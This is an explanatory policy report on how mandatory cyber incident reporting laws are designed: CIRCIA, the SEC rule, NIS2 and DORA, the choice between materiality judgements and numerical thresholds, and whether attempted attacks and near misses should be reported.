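# Design choices in mandatory incident reporting: thresholds, deadlines, protections and feedback

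## What is mandatory incident reporting, and why did voluntary sharing give way to it?

Mandatory incident reporting is a legal duty on an organisation to tell a public authority when something has gone seriously wrong in its operations. Airlines and nuclear plants have had such duties for decades. Governments now impose them for cyber incidents too: break-ins to computer systems, ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays) and outages caused by an attacker. An organisation that must report is called a covered entity. The broadest of these cyber laws in the United States is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), under which covered entities will report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Since 2026 some frontier developers, the companies that train the largest AI models, have also had reporting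 duties, so the older cyber regimes are a natural place to look for lessons.

Every mandatory reporting law has to settle which incidents count, how soon a report is due, who receives it, how far the law protects the company that files it, and what feedback that company gets.

### One report, from detection to use

When an electricity company finds that several servers have stopped responding and one contains a ransom note, its security team first has to work out how far the intruder has got. Then somebody has to decide whether the company must report the incident. The CIRCIA statute requires a report within 72 hours of when the company reasonably believes that a covered incident has occurred, and within 24 hours of any ransom payment. Most other details, including which companies and incidents the law covers, depend on a rule that CISA must write. CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical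 Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024) is the draft of that rule and is not binding.

Engineers rarely make the decision alone. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, written by lawyers advising on the coming duty, recommends involving counsel in the assessment from the start, so that the company develops its account of the facts within a legally privileged investigation.

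If the company reported the incident today, it would do so voluntarily, through a web form that CISA updated on 9 November 2026. On the form, CISA asks whether the incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and asks for the attacker's methods in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a framework of standard names for such methods (MeriTalk, 2026). The shared terms let CISA's analysts compare the electricity company's report with one from, say, a water utility in another state and recognise the same intruder in both, which neither victim could have done alone. The agency can then warn likely targets, offer the victim help and give investigators information they can use.

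Under CIRCIA, the company would have to file a supplemental report whenever it found substantial new or different information about the incident. If it had not reported the incident, CISA could ask it for information, then issue a subpoena, and then refer the matter to the Attorney General to enforce the subpoena in court.

### What the reports are for

A report like this can serve at least five purposes, and a form that suits one of them may suit the others badly.

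If the aim is to help the electricity company itself, the agency needs a telephone number and a rough description within hours, and it hardly matters if the description turns out to be wrong. If the aim is to warn other companies, they need indicators of compromise (technical traces of an attack, such as a file hash or a server address) that they can search for on their own machines while the attacker is still active. The victim's name is of little use to them. Statisticians can wait months, but they need everyone who reports to count the same things in the same way.

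Accountability conflicts with all of this. A regulator that suspects a company of neglecting its defences will ask who knew what, and when, so a company that expects those questions has reason to write a guarded report. Investors want to know what the incident will cost, and they need that information made public, which means the attacker can read it too.

In a 2023 report to Congress, the Department of Homeland Security divided existing regimes into two groups, and CISA adopted this division in its proposal. Regimes in the first group protect national security, the economy, public safety and the resilience of vital services. They tend to have short deadlines, and almost all require companies to report to a federal department or agency. Regimes in the second group protect privacy, consumers or investors. They tend to have longer deadlines and often require companies to notify the people whose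 data was stolen, sometimes instead of the government. CIRCIA belongs to the first group. The second includes the regime for listed companies run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. If the electricity company is listed, a single attack could therefore require it to send a report to CISA and publish another for its shareholders.

These are the main regimes, as they stood in early December 2026:

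| Regime | Who reports | To whom | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (US) | Critical infrastructure organisations that the final rule will define | CISA | No: the duties await the final rule |
| SEC rule (US) | Publicly traded companies | The SEC, in a public filing | Yes |
| NIS2 directive (EU) | Medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health | The national cyber response team or authority | Yes, through each member state's own law |
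| DORA regulation (EU) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Their financial supervisor | Yes, directly in every member state |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | Operators of essential services and certain digital and IT suppliers | The sector regulator and the national cyber security centre | Not while it remains a bill; narrower regulations of 2018 apply |
| Cyber Security Act 2024 (Australia) | Larger businesses and critical infrastructure operators that pay a ransom | The federal government | Yes |

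### The voluntary system and its legal shield

Some incident reporting was already mandatory before 2022. When CISA published its proposal, it counted more than three dozen federal reporting requirements already in effect, and all 50 states had data breach laws. But most of the federal requirements applied to one industry or one kind of company. No federal statute gave the government a picture of attacks across all critical infrastructure, so it relied on companies to report them voluntarily.

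Many companies did share some information. In several sectors they had formed Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, membership bodies through which companies such as banks or power companies pass warnings to one another. Legal risk was part of what kept them from sharing more. Competitors who exchange information may violate antitrust law, and a document that a company gives to the government may surface later in a lawsuit.

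Congress tried to remove that risk with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Its initials are also CISA, so this report calls it the 2015 sharing act. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025) divides the act into three parts. The first requires federal departments to set up procedures for passing threat information to companies. The second authorises companies to monitor their own networks for security purposes despite other laws on privacy and surveillance. The third protects what companies share under the act's rules. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) lists the protections, which include an antitrust exemption, the preservation of attorney-client privilege and confidential treatment of commercial information.

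The Department of Homeland Security sent private organisations 12 million unclassified indicators and defensive measures in 2020, up from 300,000 in 2017, according to WilmerHale. These figures do not show how many of the items stopped an attack. Wiley Rein credits the act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into US telecommunications networks. In that case, companies and agencies worked together to produce information that the United States passed on to 80 other countries.

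The act covers indicators and defensive measures, though, and a company can share an indicator without admitting that its systems were breached. An incident report amounts to such an admission. Legal protection makes the admission less risky but gives the company no incentive to make it.

### How the 2015 sharing act lapsed, and where it stands

Congress set the act to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025, just as the federal government shut down. A temporary extension then kept it in force until 30 January 2026, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026). The act lapsed again briefly before President Trump signed a renewal on 3 February, which applied retroactively from the original expiry date and ran to the end of September. A stopgap funding law later extended it to 11 December 2026.

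The main obstacle to a longer renewal is Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He wants an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, has accused him of confusing the act with the agency that shares its initials. Republicans lost the Senate in the November elections, so Paul will lose the chair in January.

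The quickest way to get a long extension of the act is through the annual defence bill. The version that the House passed would extend the act until 2035, and MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that 35 business associations have asked negotiators to keep the provision. But the Senate failed in July to open debate on its own version. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that by early December some lawmakers feared the defence bill would fail to pass for the first time in decades. Party leaders had also not agreed on the next stopgap when CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* appeared on 30 November. In early December the act was still in force but due to expire within days.

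The lapses are a rough test of how much the shield matters, and they give little support to the view that it is indispensable. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a membership body for companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) likewise judged that the 2025 gap had a limited effect. The test is weak, though, because the gaps were short, companies had good reason to expect a renewal, and Daniel's members had already committed to sharing. He thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged other companies from starting to share, and data on sharing would not capture that loss.

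### Why a victim gains little by reporting

The burden of reporting falls on the company that reports. Its staff write the report in the middle of an emergency, its lawyers worry about what the report concedes, and its customers may hear of the breach. ITPro's *Ransomware attacks are rising* notes that some ransomware victims would rather pay quietly than face bad publicity. Most of the benefit goes to others, who can fix the same vulnerability before the attacker reaches them. CISA also argues, in its own favour, that organisations with no duty to report under CIRCIA would benefit from wider warnings and safer software. Economists would call this a positive externality, and they usually predict that people left to choose for themselves will supply too little of it.

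The best estimate of the shortfall comes from an FBI operation against Hive, a ransomware gang. In July 2022 the FBI secretly gained access to Hive's control panel and spent seven months collecting the keys that unlock victims' data. It offered keys to more than 1,300 victims. Its agents could also see whom Hive had attacked and compare that list with the victims who had come forward. The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, put the share who had come forward at "only about 20%", according to Rev's *Attorney General Merrick Garland Makes Ransomware Announcement Transcript* (2023).

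Surveys and complaint statistics cannot provide this, since nobody knows how many victims do not report. Still, the figure is a spoken estimate about one gang over seven months. Wray did not explain how the FBI had counted, or whether a report to foreign police qualified. Some victims may also not have needed to call because the FBI called them first.

Lisa Monaco, then Deputy Attorney General, told victims at the same event that "it pays to come forward", and it did for some, including a Texas school district that avoided a $5 million ransom. But Wray added that the bureau had found and helped many victims who had never reported. He warned that this would not always be possible, but a company listening to him could reasonably have concluded that those victims had lost little by staying silent.

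### What SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline showed Congress

Wray spoke ten months after CIRCIA became law, so the Hive figure confirmed a suspicion that Congress had already acted on. IBM's *CISA releases landmark cyber incident reporting proposal* names three attacks as the law's main inspiration: the compromise of software from the supplier SolarWinds, which came to light in 2020, the attack on Microsoft's Exchange email server, and the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel along the US East Coast. The Senate's homeland security committee wrote in a December 2021 fact sheet, which CISA quotes, that "no one U.S. Government agency has visibility into all cyber-attacks" on the country's critical infrastructure.

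SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline bear on that complaint in different ways. In an attack through a supplier's software, as with SolarWinds, each customer sees one odd event on its own network, and only someone who collects many such reports can recognise a campaign. In a ransom case such as Colonial Pipeline, the victim and the criminal can keep the payment private, so CIRCIA sets a separate deadline for reporting ransom payments, shorter than the one for incidents. Neither attack proves that a reporting duty would have limited the damage. A company cannot report an intruder it has not noticed, and a supplier compromise can go unnoticed for a long time.

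### The case against compulsion

Industry's most common objection is the burden. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover 316,244 entities, which would send 210,525 reports between 2023 and 2033, at a cost of $1.4 billion to industry and $1.2 billion to the federal government. Industry's share is roughly $4,400 per entity over eleven years, which is not much for a large company. The largest item is the time staff would spend learning what the rule requires, followed by the storage of data and records, and then the reporting itself. On these numbers, at least a third of the covered entities would never file a report, but all of them would have to study the rule. CISA's summary describes the benefits but puts no dollar value on them.

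Duplication is the more serious complaint. Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* objects that the proposal widens federal reporting without harmonising it with companies' existing duties. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that about 72,000 of the entities it would cover are defence contractors and subcontractors that already report to the Pentagon. Emil Sayegh, head of the compliance firm CyberSheath, told the magazine that the last thing a company needs while it is fighting an intruder is "to send several forms to different entities". Under CIRCIA, a company that has sent substantially similar information to another agency in a similar time need not repeat it to CISA, but only if the two agencies have signed an agreement.

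Critics also fear that companies facing a deadline and a possible subpoena may report only the minimum the law requires, rather than trying to be useful as a volunteer would. The advice to involve lawyers from the first hour suggests how this could happen. Another worry is that companies will trust CISA less, since it has worked with them as a partner and Sayegh expects CIRCIA to make it "a meaningful enforcement authority". Congress tried to soften the change by shielding the reports from freedom of information requests and certain legal uses, but Frank Balonis of the security firm Kiteworks pointed out to Infosecurity Magazine that the protection does not cover the underlying incident.

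Supporters of mandatory reporting can reply that about four in five of Hive's victims did not report the attacks, even though the voluntary system had sharing centres, a liability shield for most of a decade and an FBI that handed out free decryption keys. Even a thin report from each victim would have given the government more information. This seems right, but a reporting duty applies only to covered entities. One of the victims Wray described, a local clinic whose doctor also looked after the computers, would probably fall below the size threshold in CISA's proposal. Other organisations also benefit only if the agency has enough staff to read the reports and send out warnings. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA had been issuing fewer alerts, which he attributed to cuts in staff and money.

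### Why the CIRCIA rule is late

Incident reporting is still voluntary for most American companies. President Biden signed CIRCIA on 15 March 2022. CISA published its proposed rule on 4 April 2024, and the statute gave it 18 months from then to issue the final rule. The agency missed that deadline in October 2025, then its own target of May 2026 and another in September. On 1 October 2026 it sent a final rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews major regulations. MeriTalk reported that the rule was still there on 11 November.

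The law firm Hunton (2026) attributes much of the delay to the large number of public comments. Commenters had asked for a narrower scope, clearer definitions and a better fit with other federal rules, and CISA said it wanted to streamline the requirements in response. CISA then scheduled another round of public meetings for March and April 2026, but a lapse in its parent department's funding delayed them until June, when more than 1,200 people took part. Sayegh also blames the strain that the shutdowns put on the agency's budget.

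The text under review is not public, so nobody outside government knows how far CISA has cut back the 2024 proposal. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect early in 2027. Until then, a power company or hospital that suffers a serious attack does not have to report it to CISA under CIRCIA, although it may have to report it to someone else.

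## Should the threshold be a judgement of materiality or a fixed criterion?

Companies have far more cyber incidents than any agency would want reported, so every reporting law needs a threshold. The threshold proposed for CIRCIA is among the most disputed parts of the unfinished rule. Critics say the 2024 draft is ambiguous about which incidents a company must report, according to Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026).

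A law can let the company judge whether an incident must be reported. US securities law does this with its materiality standard, under which a company considers whether the incident would matter to a reasonable investor. Or a law can set a fixed criterion based on an observable fact, such as 30 minutes of outage or 100,000 affected customers. Most cyber regimes combine the two.

### What makes an incident material

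The materiality test comes from two US Supreme Court decisions. In *TSC Industries v. Northway*, the Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. The fact need not have changed the shareholder's decision, as long as it would have significantly altered the overall picture. In *Basic v. Levinson*, the Court weighed the probability of an uncertain event against its magnitude, so a small chance of a very large loss can be material. The SEC applies the test to cyber incidents at listed companies, which must publicly disclose the material ones.

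Suppose a listed retailer with annual profits of $200 million finds an intruder in its database of customers' card numbers. Its investigators estimate a one in five chance that the intruder copied the data, in which case refunds, lawsuits and lost business would cost about $150 million. The expected loss is $30 million, or 15% of a year's profit, so the company would probably have to treat the incident as material before knowing whether anything was stolen. If the chance were one in a hundred, the expected loss would be $1.5 million, and the company could more easily defend not reporting the incident.

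The result depends heavily on a guess about probability that the company makes itself, in the first days, when it has an interest in the answer. If the retailer's investigators put the chance at one in twenty, the expected loss falls to $7.5 million, and lawyers could argue that this is material or that it is not. The calculation is a simplification, because courts do not decide materiality by multiplying probability by loss, and a real company would also consider its reputation and the likely reaction of regulators.

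The test also measures harm to shareholders, which may have little to do with harm to anyone else. A $5 million loss could be material to a small company but trivial to a large one. An attack that endangers a town's water supply might cost a large utility group very little.

### CIRCIA's proposed test

CISA proposed a test based on harm to the victim's systems and operations. A covered entity would have to report a "substantial cyber incident", which means an incident that leads to at least one of four impacts:

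- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in its systems, meaning that somebody reads data without permission, alters it or makes it unreachable;
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations;
- a disruption of its ability to do business or to deliver goods and services;
- unauthorised access to its systems or data through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud provider, or through tampered software.

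Most of the difficulty comes from adjectives such as "substantial". Whether a loss is substantial would depend on its type, volume, impact and duration, with no numerical threshold for any of them. Congress did not qualify business disruption in this way, but CISA interpreted it as if it had, so that companies would not have to report brief or minor interruptions. CISA deliberately left access through a supplier unqualified so that, in a campaign like SolarWinds, it would also hear from customers with minor intrusions.

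In other respects, the company has less to judge under the proposal. It does not have to decide whether the attacker's method was new or clever. Congress told CISA to consider this, but CISA left it out, partly because it wants to warn people about old methods that still work. The company also does not have to decide whether the affected system was critical, a test some commenters wanted. It must report an attack only if the impact actually occurred, so it need not report one that its firewall stopped.

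To clarify the adjectives, CISA listed ten examples of incidents that would probably qualify and five that probably would not. The first list includes an attack that makes a service unavailable to customers "for an extended period of time", and the second includes a brief outage of a public website that provides no critical service. The agency added that a short outage might still be significant for a webmail provider, whose website is its business. It also said that no example is definitive and that companies would have to assess each case on its facts.

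### The European numbers

The EU's financial regulation, DORA, relies much more on counting. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets out the criteria financial firms use to decide whether an incident is "major" and therefore reportable. An incident meets the criterion for clients and counterparts if, for example, it affects more than 10% of the clients who use the affected service, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 30% of the financial counterparts whose business is connected with the service. The regulation calls these figures "materiality thresholds", but they are unrelated to the investor test.

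The 10% limit is reached first at firms with fewer than 1 million clients on the affected service, and the limit of 100,000 clients is reached first at larger firms. A small bank with 5,000 clients on the service reaches the 10% limit when a little over 500 are affected. For a bank with 20 million, 10% would be 2 million, so the limit of 100,000 applies well before that.

According to a summary of the European Securities and Markets Authority's *Final report on Draft Regulatory Technical Standards* (2024), the EU's financial supervisors changed their draft so that, regardless of these numbers, an incident can be major only if it affects critical services. They also adjusted the thresholds for clients and counterparties to reduce the number of reports.

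NIS2, the EU's broader cybersecurity directive, has numerical criteria for only some of the organisations it covers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets them for digital businesses such as cloud providers, data centres, online marketplaces, search engines and social networks. Hospitals and power companies must apply the directive's general definition of a significant incident and their own country's law.

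For the digital businesses, an incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. The 5% figure matters only to companies with a turnover below €10 million. Springlex's *Article 3 Significant incidents* (2024), which reproduces the provision, also lists the theft of trade secrets. Further criteria apply to particular services. According to A&O Shearman's *EU digital providers under NIS2 get final implementing regulation on cybersecurity*, a cloud provider must report if its service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, and another criterion concerns limited availability for more than 5% of users or 1 million users.

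### Three hard cases

The differences are easier to see when we compare how each standard would treat the same incident, the CrowdStrike case of July 2024. Of these rules, only the SEC's already applied at the time, so what the others would have required is hypothetical.

**Ransomware encrypts one hospital billing server.** The doctors can still work, but the hospital cannot send bills for a week. If the hospital belongs to a large listed chain, investors would hardly notice, unless the attacker also stole patient records and lawsuits seemed likely. If it is a public or charitable hospital, it has no shareholders and the SEC's rule does not apply. Under CIRCIA's proposal, a covered hospital would probably have to report, because CISA lists the encryption of any "core business system" among its examples.

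The European numerical thresholds fit this case badly. NIS2's numerical criteria do not cover hospitals, and if they did, the outcome would depend on whether the incident could cause a loss above €500,000. Late bills that patients eventually pay are not a loss, so the hospital might not reach that threshold. DORA would apply only if the server belonged to a financial firm, such as an insurer. Nearly all the clients billed through the server might then count as affected, far above the 10% threshold, but the insurer would still have to check the condition about critical services.

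If a foreign intelligence service reads an engineering company's email and design files for eighteen months without disrupting anything, whether the intrusion is material depends on what the service took. Designs for the company's next product might matter a great deal to investors. But if the files describe a customer's military base, the theft mostly harms the country and has little effect on the company's share price.

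CIRCIA's proposal works best for intrusions that don't disrupt service. CISA would typically treat persistent access by an intruder as a substantial loss of confidentiality, even if nothing stopped working. Brief access could also qualify if the intruder reached an especially valuable system, such as a domain controller, which controls who can log in to a network. A threshold based on the number of customers without service would miss these intrusions. NIS2 addresses this with a criterion on trade secrets and DORA with a separate one on data losses, but neither criterion counts users or minutes.

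In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed Windows computers around the world. There was no attacker, but the materiality test does not depend on the cause. An airline that lost enough money would therefore have had a material event, whichever heading it used to disclose it.

CIRCIA's proposed rule would exclude an event like the CrowdStrike outage almost completely, despite the scale of the disruption. It defines a cyber incident as something done "without lawful authority" and exempts incidents that someone causes in good faith while acting at the system owner's request. CISA gives the example of a contractor who causes an outage by mistakenly misconfiguring a device. A company that did not yet know the cause and reasonably believed it was under attack would have had to report, but it would have had 72 hours to find out, and CrowdStrike's customers learned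 the cause much sooner.

NIS2 takes the opposite approach. Its definition of an incident, quoted in Springlex's *Article 7 Significant incidents with regard to cloud computing service providers* (2024), is an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, whether or not there was an attacker. According to the European Commission's recitals, the security duties in the same regulation also cover fire, flood, system failure and human error. A cloud provider whose service was down for 31 minutes because of an update would have to report the outage.

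This last difference comes from the purpose of each law, not from the choice between judgement and numbers. CISA wants to track adversaries, and a faulty update contains no information about them. A regulator that wants hospitals and banks to keep working has good reason to care about any outage, whoever caused it. A legislature therefore has to decide which harms should be reported before it chooses between a qualitative threshold and a numerical one.

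### The threshold as a screening test

A reporting threshold works much like a medical screening test. It should catch serious incidents and let trivial ones pass, but it will miss some serious incidents and catch some trivial ones.

In this invented example, companies have 1,000 serious incidents and 99,000 trivial ones in a year. A high threshold captures 60% of the serious incidents and 0.5% of the trivial ones. A middle threshold captures 80% and 5%, and a low one captures 95% and 30%.

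| Threshold | Serious incidents reported | Serious incidents missed | Trivial incidents reported | Share of reports that are serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 400 | 495 | 55% |
| Middle | 800 | 200 | 4,950 | 14% |
| Low | 950 | 50 | 29,700 | 3% |

Because serious incidents are rare, even the middle threshold, which only one trivial incident in twenty meets, brings the agency about six trivial reports for every serious one. The number of trivial reports added for each additional serious one also rises steeply as the threshold is lowered. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one brings in 200 more serious incidents, with about 22 trivial reports for each. Moving from the middle to the low one brings in another 150, with 165 trivial reports for each.

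Whether the low threshold is worth the extra reports depends on what the agency does with them. If an analyst needs an hour for each, the extra reports would occupy about 14 people for a year. That might be worthwhile if one of the 150 incidents were as serious as SolarWinds. It would be a poor use of money if the agency only wanted annual statistics, which it could get from a sample. The low threshold also creates work for companies, which have to investigate each incident well enough to describe it.

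The choice between judgement and a fixed criterion affects both where the threshold sits and how well it separates serious incidents from trivial ones. When every company judges for itself, two companies with identical incidents may decide differently about whether to report, so the reports depend partly on how cautious each company's lawyers are. A fixed criterion removes that variation, but it measures only a proxy for seriousness. If the criterion is the number of people affected, an outage that stops 100,000 people from opening a shop's loyalty app counts for more than one that stops 500 patients from getting dialysis.

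### How many reports, and the complaint about flooding

The CIRCIA estimates mentioned earlier, 210,525 reports from 316,244 covered entities, span the eleven years from 2023 to 2033. No company would have had to report in the first of those years. If reporting had begun in 2026, as the statutory timetable suggested, the average would have been about 26,000 reports a year, or 72 a day. This fits the "tens of thousands" in the first year that Federal News Network reported when the proposal came out. The number of separate incidents would be lower, because the total includes supplemental reports and reports of ransom payments.

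CISA put the combined cost to industry and government at $2.6 billion, or $244.6 million a year after discounting. The government's share is about $5,700 per report, which pays for the staff and technology to receive, analyse and share the information. Most of industry's share would vary little with the number of reports, because the largest item is the time companies spend learning the rule. Raising the threshold would therefore save industry relatively little unless it also made the rule easier to understand. Reducing the number of covered entities would save more.

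Industry nevertheless objected strongly to the threshold. Commenters feared a definition that would flood the agency with reports of low-impact incidents, according to Wiley Rein's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). The agency responded by asking for examples of incidents that should not count as substantial. It also asked whether its own examples were accurate, according to Mondaq's *CISA Announces New CIRCIA Town Halls Focused On "Scope And Burden"*.

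The complaint came up again at the town halls of June 2026. The lawyers Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) report in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* that several participants expected the standard to cause over-reporting and inundate CISA with low-value information. One reason is that an incident would count even if it affected nothing the company regards as critical infrastructure. Officials made no promises, but when speakers asked them to narrow the rule, the officials often asked for proposed wording, examples or objective criteria. Fein and colleagues take this as a sign that the agency is considering clarifications, although they doubt that the requirements as a whole will change much.

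Some of this pressure comes from Congress. Representative Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House homeland security committee, called the draft "not good" and said it was not what Congress had intended, according to Federal News Network. His main concern was that CIRCIA would become one more reporting regime among many.

CISA answered in 2024 that the statute already excludes routine incidents. The agency also has limited discretion over the threshold, because it reads the minimum requirements Congress set for a substantial incident as allowing it to raise the threshold but not lower it.

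The critics are right that the wording is vague, and vague wording combined with possible enforcement encourages companies to report when in doubt. CISA itself advises companies that are unsure to report or call. The prediction of a flood of reports is harder to assess, because an incident that looks trivial to one company may be valuable to an agency that has received forty similar reports. Complaints will also tend to push a threshold upwards even when it is already too high, because useless reports are easy to see and nobody can count the serious incidents that stayed below the threshold.

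### What each standard does to behaviour

The best argument for judgement is that legislators cannot list everything that might go wrong. A standard such as "serious impact on safety" can cover an attack that nobody has thought of yet. It can also take account of the victim, as in the example of the webmail provider.

But judgement takes time that the company needs for other things. Mondaq's *What CIRCIA Means For The Nation's Critical Infrastructure* points out that deciding whether an event qualifies, and who has the authority to decide, takes hours in the middle of an emergency. If the reporting clock starts only when the company finds the incident material, slow deliberation also postpones the deadline. A company that would rather not report can choose a reading of "substantial" that excludes the incident. To challenge this, a regulator must show that the judgement was unreasonable on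 the facts known at the time, which is much harder than showing from a server log that a service was down for 45 minutes.

Fixed criteria make reporting decisions faster and easier to check. A cloud provider can program its monitoring system to alert the legal team after 30 minutes of outage, without an executive having to judge whether the outage is material. The advantage is smaller for other measures. A bank may need days to find out how many clients an incident affected, and at first it can only forecast the financial loss. NIS2 includes losses that an incident is "capable of causing", so its financial criterion requires judgement even though it looks fixed.

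Providers can also game numerical thresholds. They might restore a minimal service after 29 minutes, define the affected service so broadly that the affected clients make up less than 10% of its users, or treat one long problem as several short ones. The EU anticipated the last of these. Under NIS2's implementing regulation, incidents with the same apparent root cause that occur at least twice within six months count as one significant incident if together they pass the financial threshold, as A&O Shearman explain. DORA similarly requires all but the smallest financial firms to look for recurring incidents every month. But the NIS2 rule would still miss repeated short outages that cost the provider little, even if they caused customers a lot of frustration.

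Finally, fixed numerical thresholds become outdated. With inflation at 3% a year, €500,000 loses about a quarter of its value in ten years, so companies would gradually have to report losses that are smaller in real terms. Similarly, 1 million users becomes a smaller share of a service's users as the service grows. Regulators can update these figures, but the delays to CIRCIA's final rule suggest that an outdated one could remain in an American regulation for a long time.

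### Combining the two

Most of these regimes already combine judgement with fixed criteria. DORA applies its numerical thresholds only to incidents that affected critical services, which is a qualitative condition. This excludes large but harmless incidents, but it leads to disputes over which services are critical. CIRCIA's proposal starts from a qualitative standard and narrows it with examples. The examples help with similar cases but give little guidance on how long an "extended period" is.

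A third design would require a company to report any incident that crossed a numerical threshold, and any other incident of comparable seriousness. The NIS2 criteria for digital businesses come close to this, since either a long outage or the theft of trade secrets is enough to make an incident reportable. Companies could still keep an incident just below the threshold, but they would have to report it if it was serious. However, judging seriousness would depend on the same self-interested judgement as the materiality test, and that judgement would matter most for intrusions that only the victim knows about.

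There is little direct evidence that any of these designs misses fewer serious incidents, so the case for the third rests mainly on the hard cases. Because outages can be counted and espionage cannot, there is reason to define a reportable outage with numbers and reportable espionage in words. CISA could do this within the statute, as long as its numbers did not fall below the floor that Congress set. It could state how many hours of disruption make an incident substantial and keep the current wording for persistent access and supplier compromises. However, one figure would not suit all 16 sectors. An hour without emergency calls can lead to deaths, while a car factory can lose its ordering system for an hour and catch up by evening. The agency would need separate figures for each sector, and each would lengthen a rule that companies already find hard to read.

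## Should attempted attacks and near misses be reported?

Most cyber reporting laws base their thresholds on harm that has already happened. An agency that relies on them therefore hears mainly from companies that an attacker has harmed, and little from companies that stopped the same attacker. Those companies may know just as much about the attacker's method and have more time to describe it.

### What harmless events can teach

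The most common harmless event at an electricity company is a routine probe. A program on the internet checks the addresses of the company and many other organisations for open ports, the numbered entry points through which a computer accepts connections, and the company's firewall drops the traffic. An agency would learn almost nothing from one such report. From a million, it might learn which software flaws attackers were looking for that month, but it could find this out more cheaply by connecting a few monitored machines of its own to the internet.

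A targeted attempt that fails is more informative. For example, an attacker might email three of a power company's control-room engineers by name, or try passwords stolen from one of its contractors. Such an attempt suggests that someone wants to get into power companies in particular, and shows how they are trying to do it. The company can share the email's sender address and attachment as indicators of compromise, which a utility with weaker defences may find on its own network.

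Sometimes an intruder gets in but staff notice before any damage is done. This is probably the most useful kind of event to report, because it shows which defence failed and which one worked. It is also embarrassing, especially if the intruder had been inside for months and an engineer found the evidence by luck.

An engineer may also discover that a remote-access server still has its default password, although the logs show that nobody has used it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, distinguishes such conditions from near misses, the events that could have caused harm but did not. Reporting the weakness could help every company with the same server, but the report would also be useful to an attacker until those companies had fixed it.

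Safety researchers value near misses partly because there are so many of them. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses may be up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

An agency cannot collect every near miss, because at the same ratio there would be too many to read. If CISA received 300 near misses for each of the roughly 26,000 reports a year it expected under CIRCIA, it would have nearly 8 million to read. At an hour each, that would take more than 4,000 analysts, even with routine probes left out. The medical ratio may not hold for cyberattacks, but the true ratio would have to be far lower for the total to be manageable.

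Reports of failed attacks also lose value faster than reports of accidental near misses. A badly marked runway confuses pilots in the same way until somebody repaints it, so a report about it can stay useful for years. An attacker who fails at one company can change methods or try another company the same day, so an agency has to read these reports quickly to warn potential targets in time.

### How attempts became reportable in US electricity

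The US electricity industry has tried making attempted attacks reportable. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) drafts and enforces mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, subject to approval by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Under the standard in force in the mid-2010s, a utility had to report a cyber incident only if the incident had "compromised or disrupted one or more reliability tasks", the jobs that keep the grid stable. No utility reported such an incident in 2015 or 2016.

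FERC doubted that the count of zero for 2016 reflected the real threat. Its *Cyber Security Incident Reporting Reliability Standards* (2018), known as Order 848, compared that count with two others. The Department of Energy's reporting form had produced four cases that year, two actual cyberattacks and two suspected ones. A federal response team for industrial control systems had responded to 59 incidents in the energy sector, although that figure includes oil and gas companies. NERC itself had recommended counting incidents without consequences that "might be precursors to something more serious".

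Order 848 required NERC to make utilities report attempted as well as successful attacks. The duty would cover only the electronic perimeter around important control systems and the devices that guard or monitor it, such as firewalls and login servers. NERC would also have to publish an anonymised summary of the reports each year.

Many in the industry objected. The transmission company ITC described a "regular stream" of phishing emails, untargeted malware and attempted firewall breaches that had almost no chance of success. EnergySec, an industry security group, said that most failed logins were benign and that deciding which ones were attempted attacks was highly subjective. Trade associations warned that compulsory reports would draw staff away from the voluntary sharing they already did.

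FERC replied that the guarded systems are separate from a utility's ordinary office network and should see much less of this traffic. It added that utilities already had to log failed logins, so the extra burden would be small. The second point is only partly convincing, because logging a failed login is automatic, but a person has to decide whether it was an attack.

FERC loosely defined an attempted compromise as "an unauthorized access attempt or other confirmed suspicious activity" and left the exact threshold to NERC. NERC's revised standard, CIP-008-6, in turn requires each utility to write its own criteria for what counts as an attempt. When FERC approved the standard in June 2019, it recorded NERC's reasoning that utilities build their systems differently, so each utility's own criteria would identify suspicious activity on its network better than a uniform rule would.

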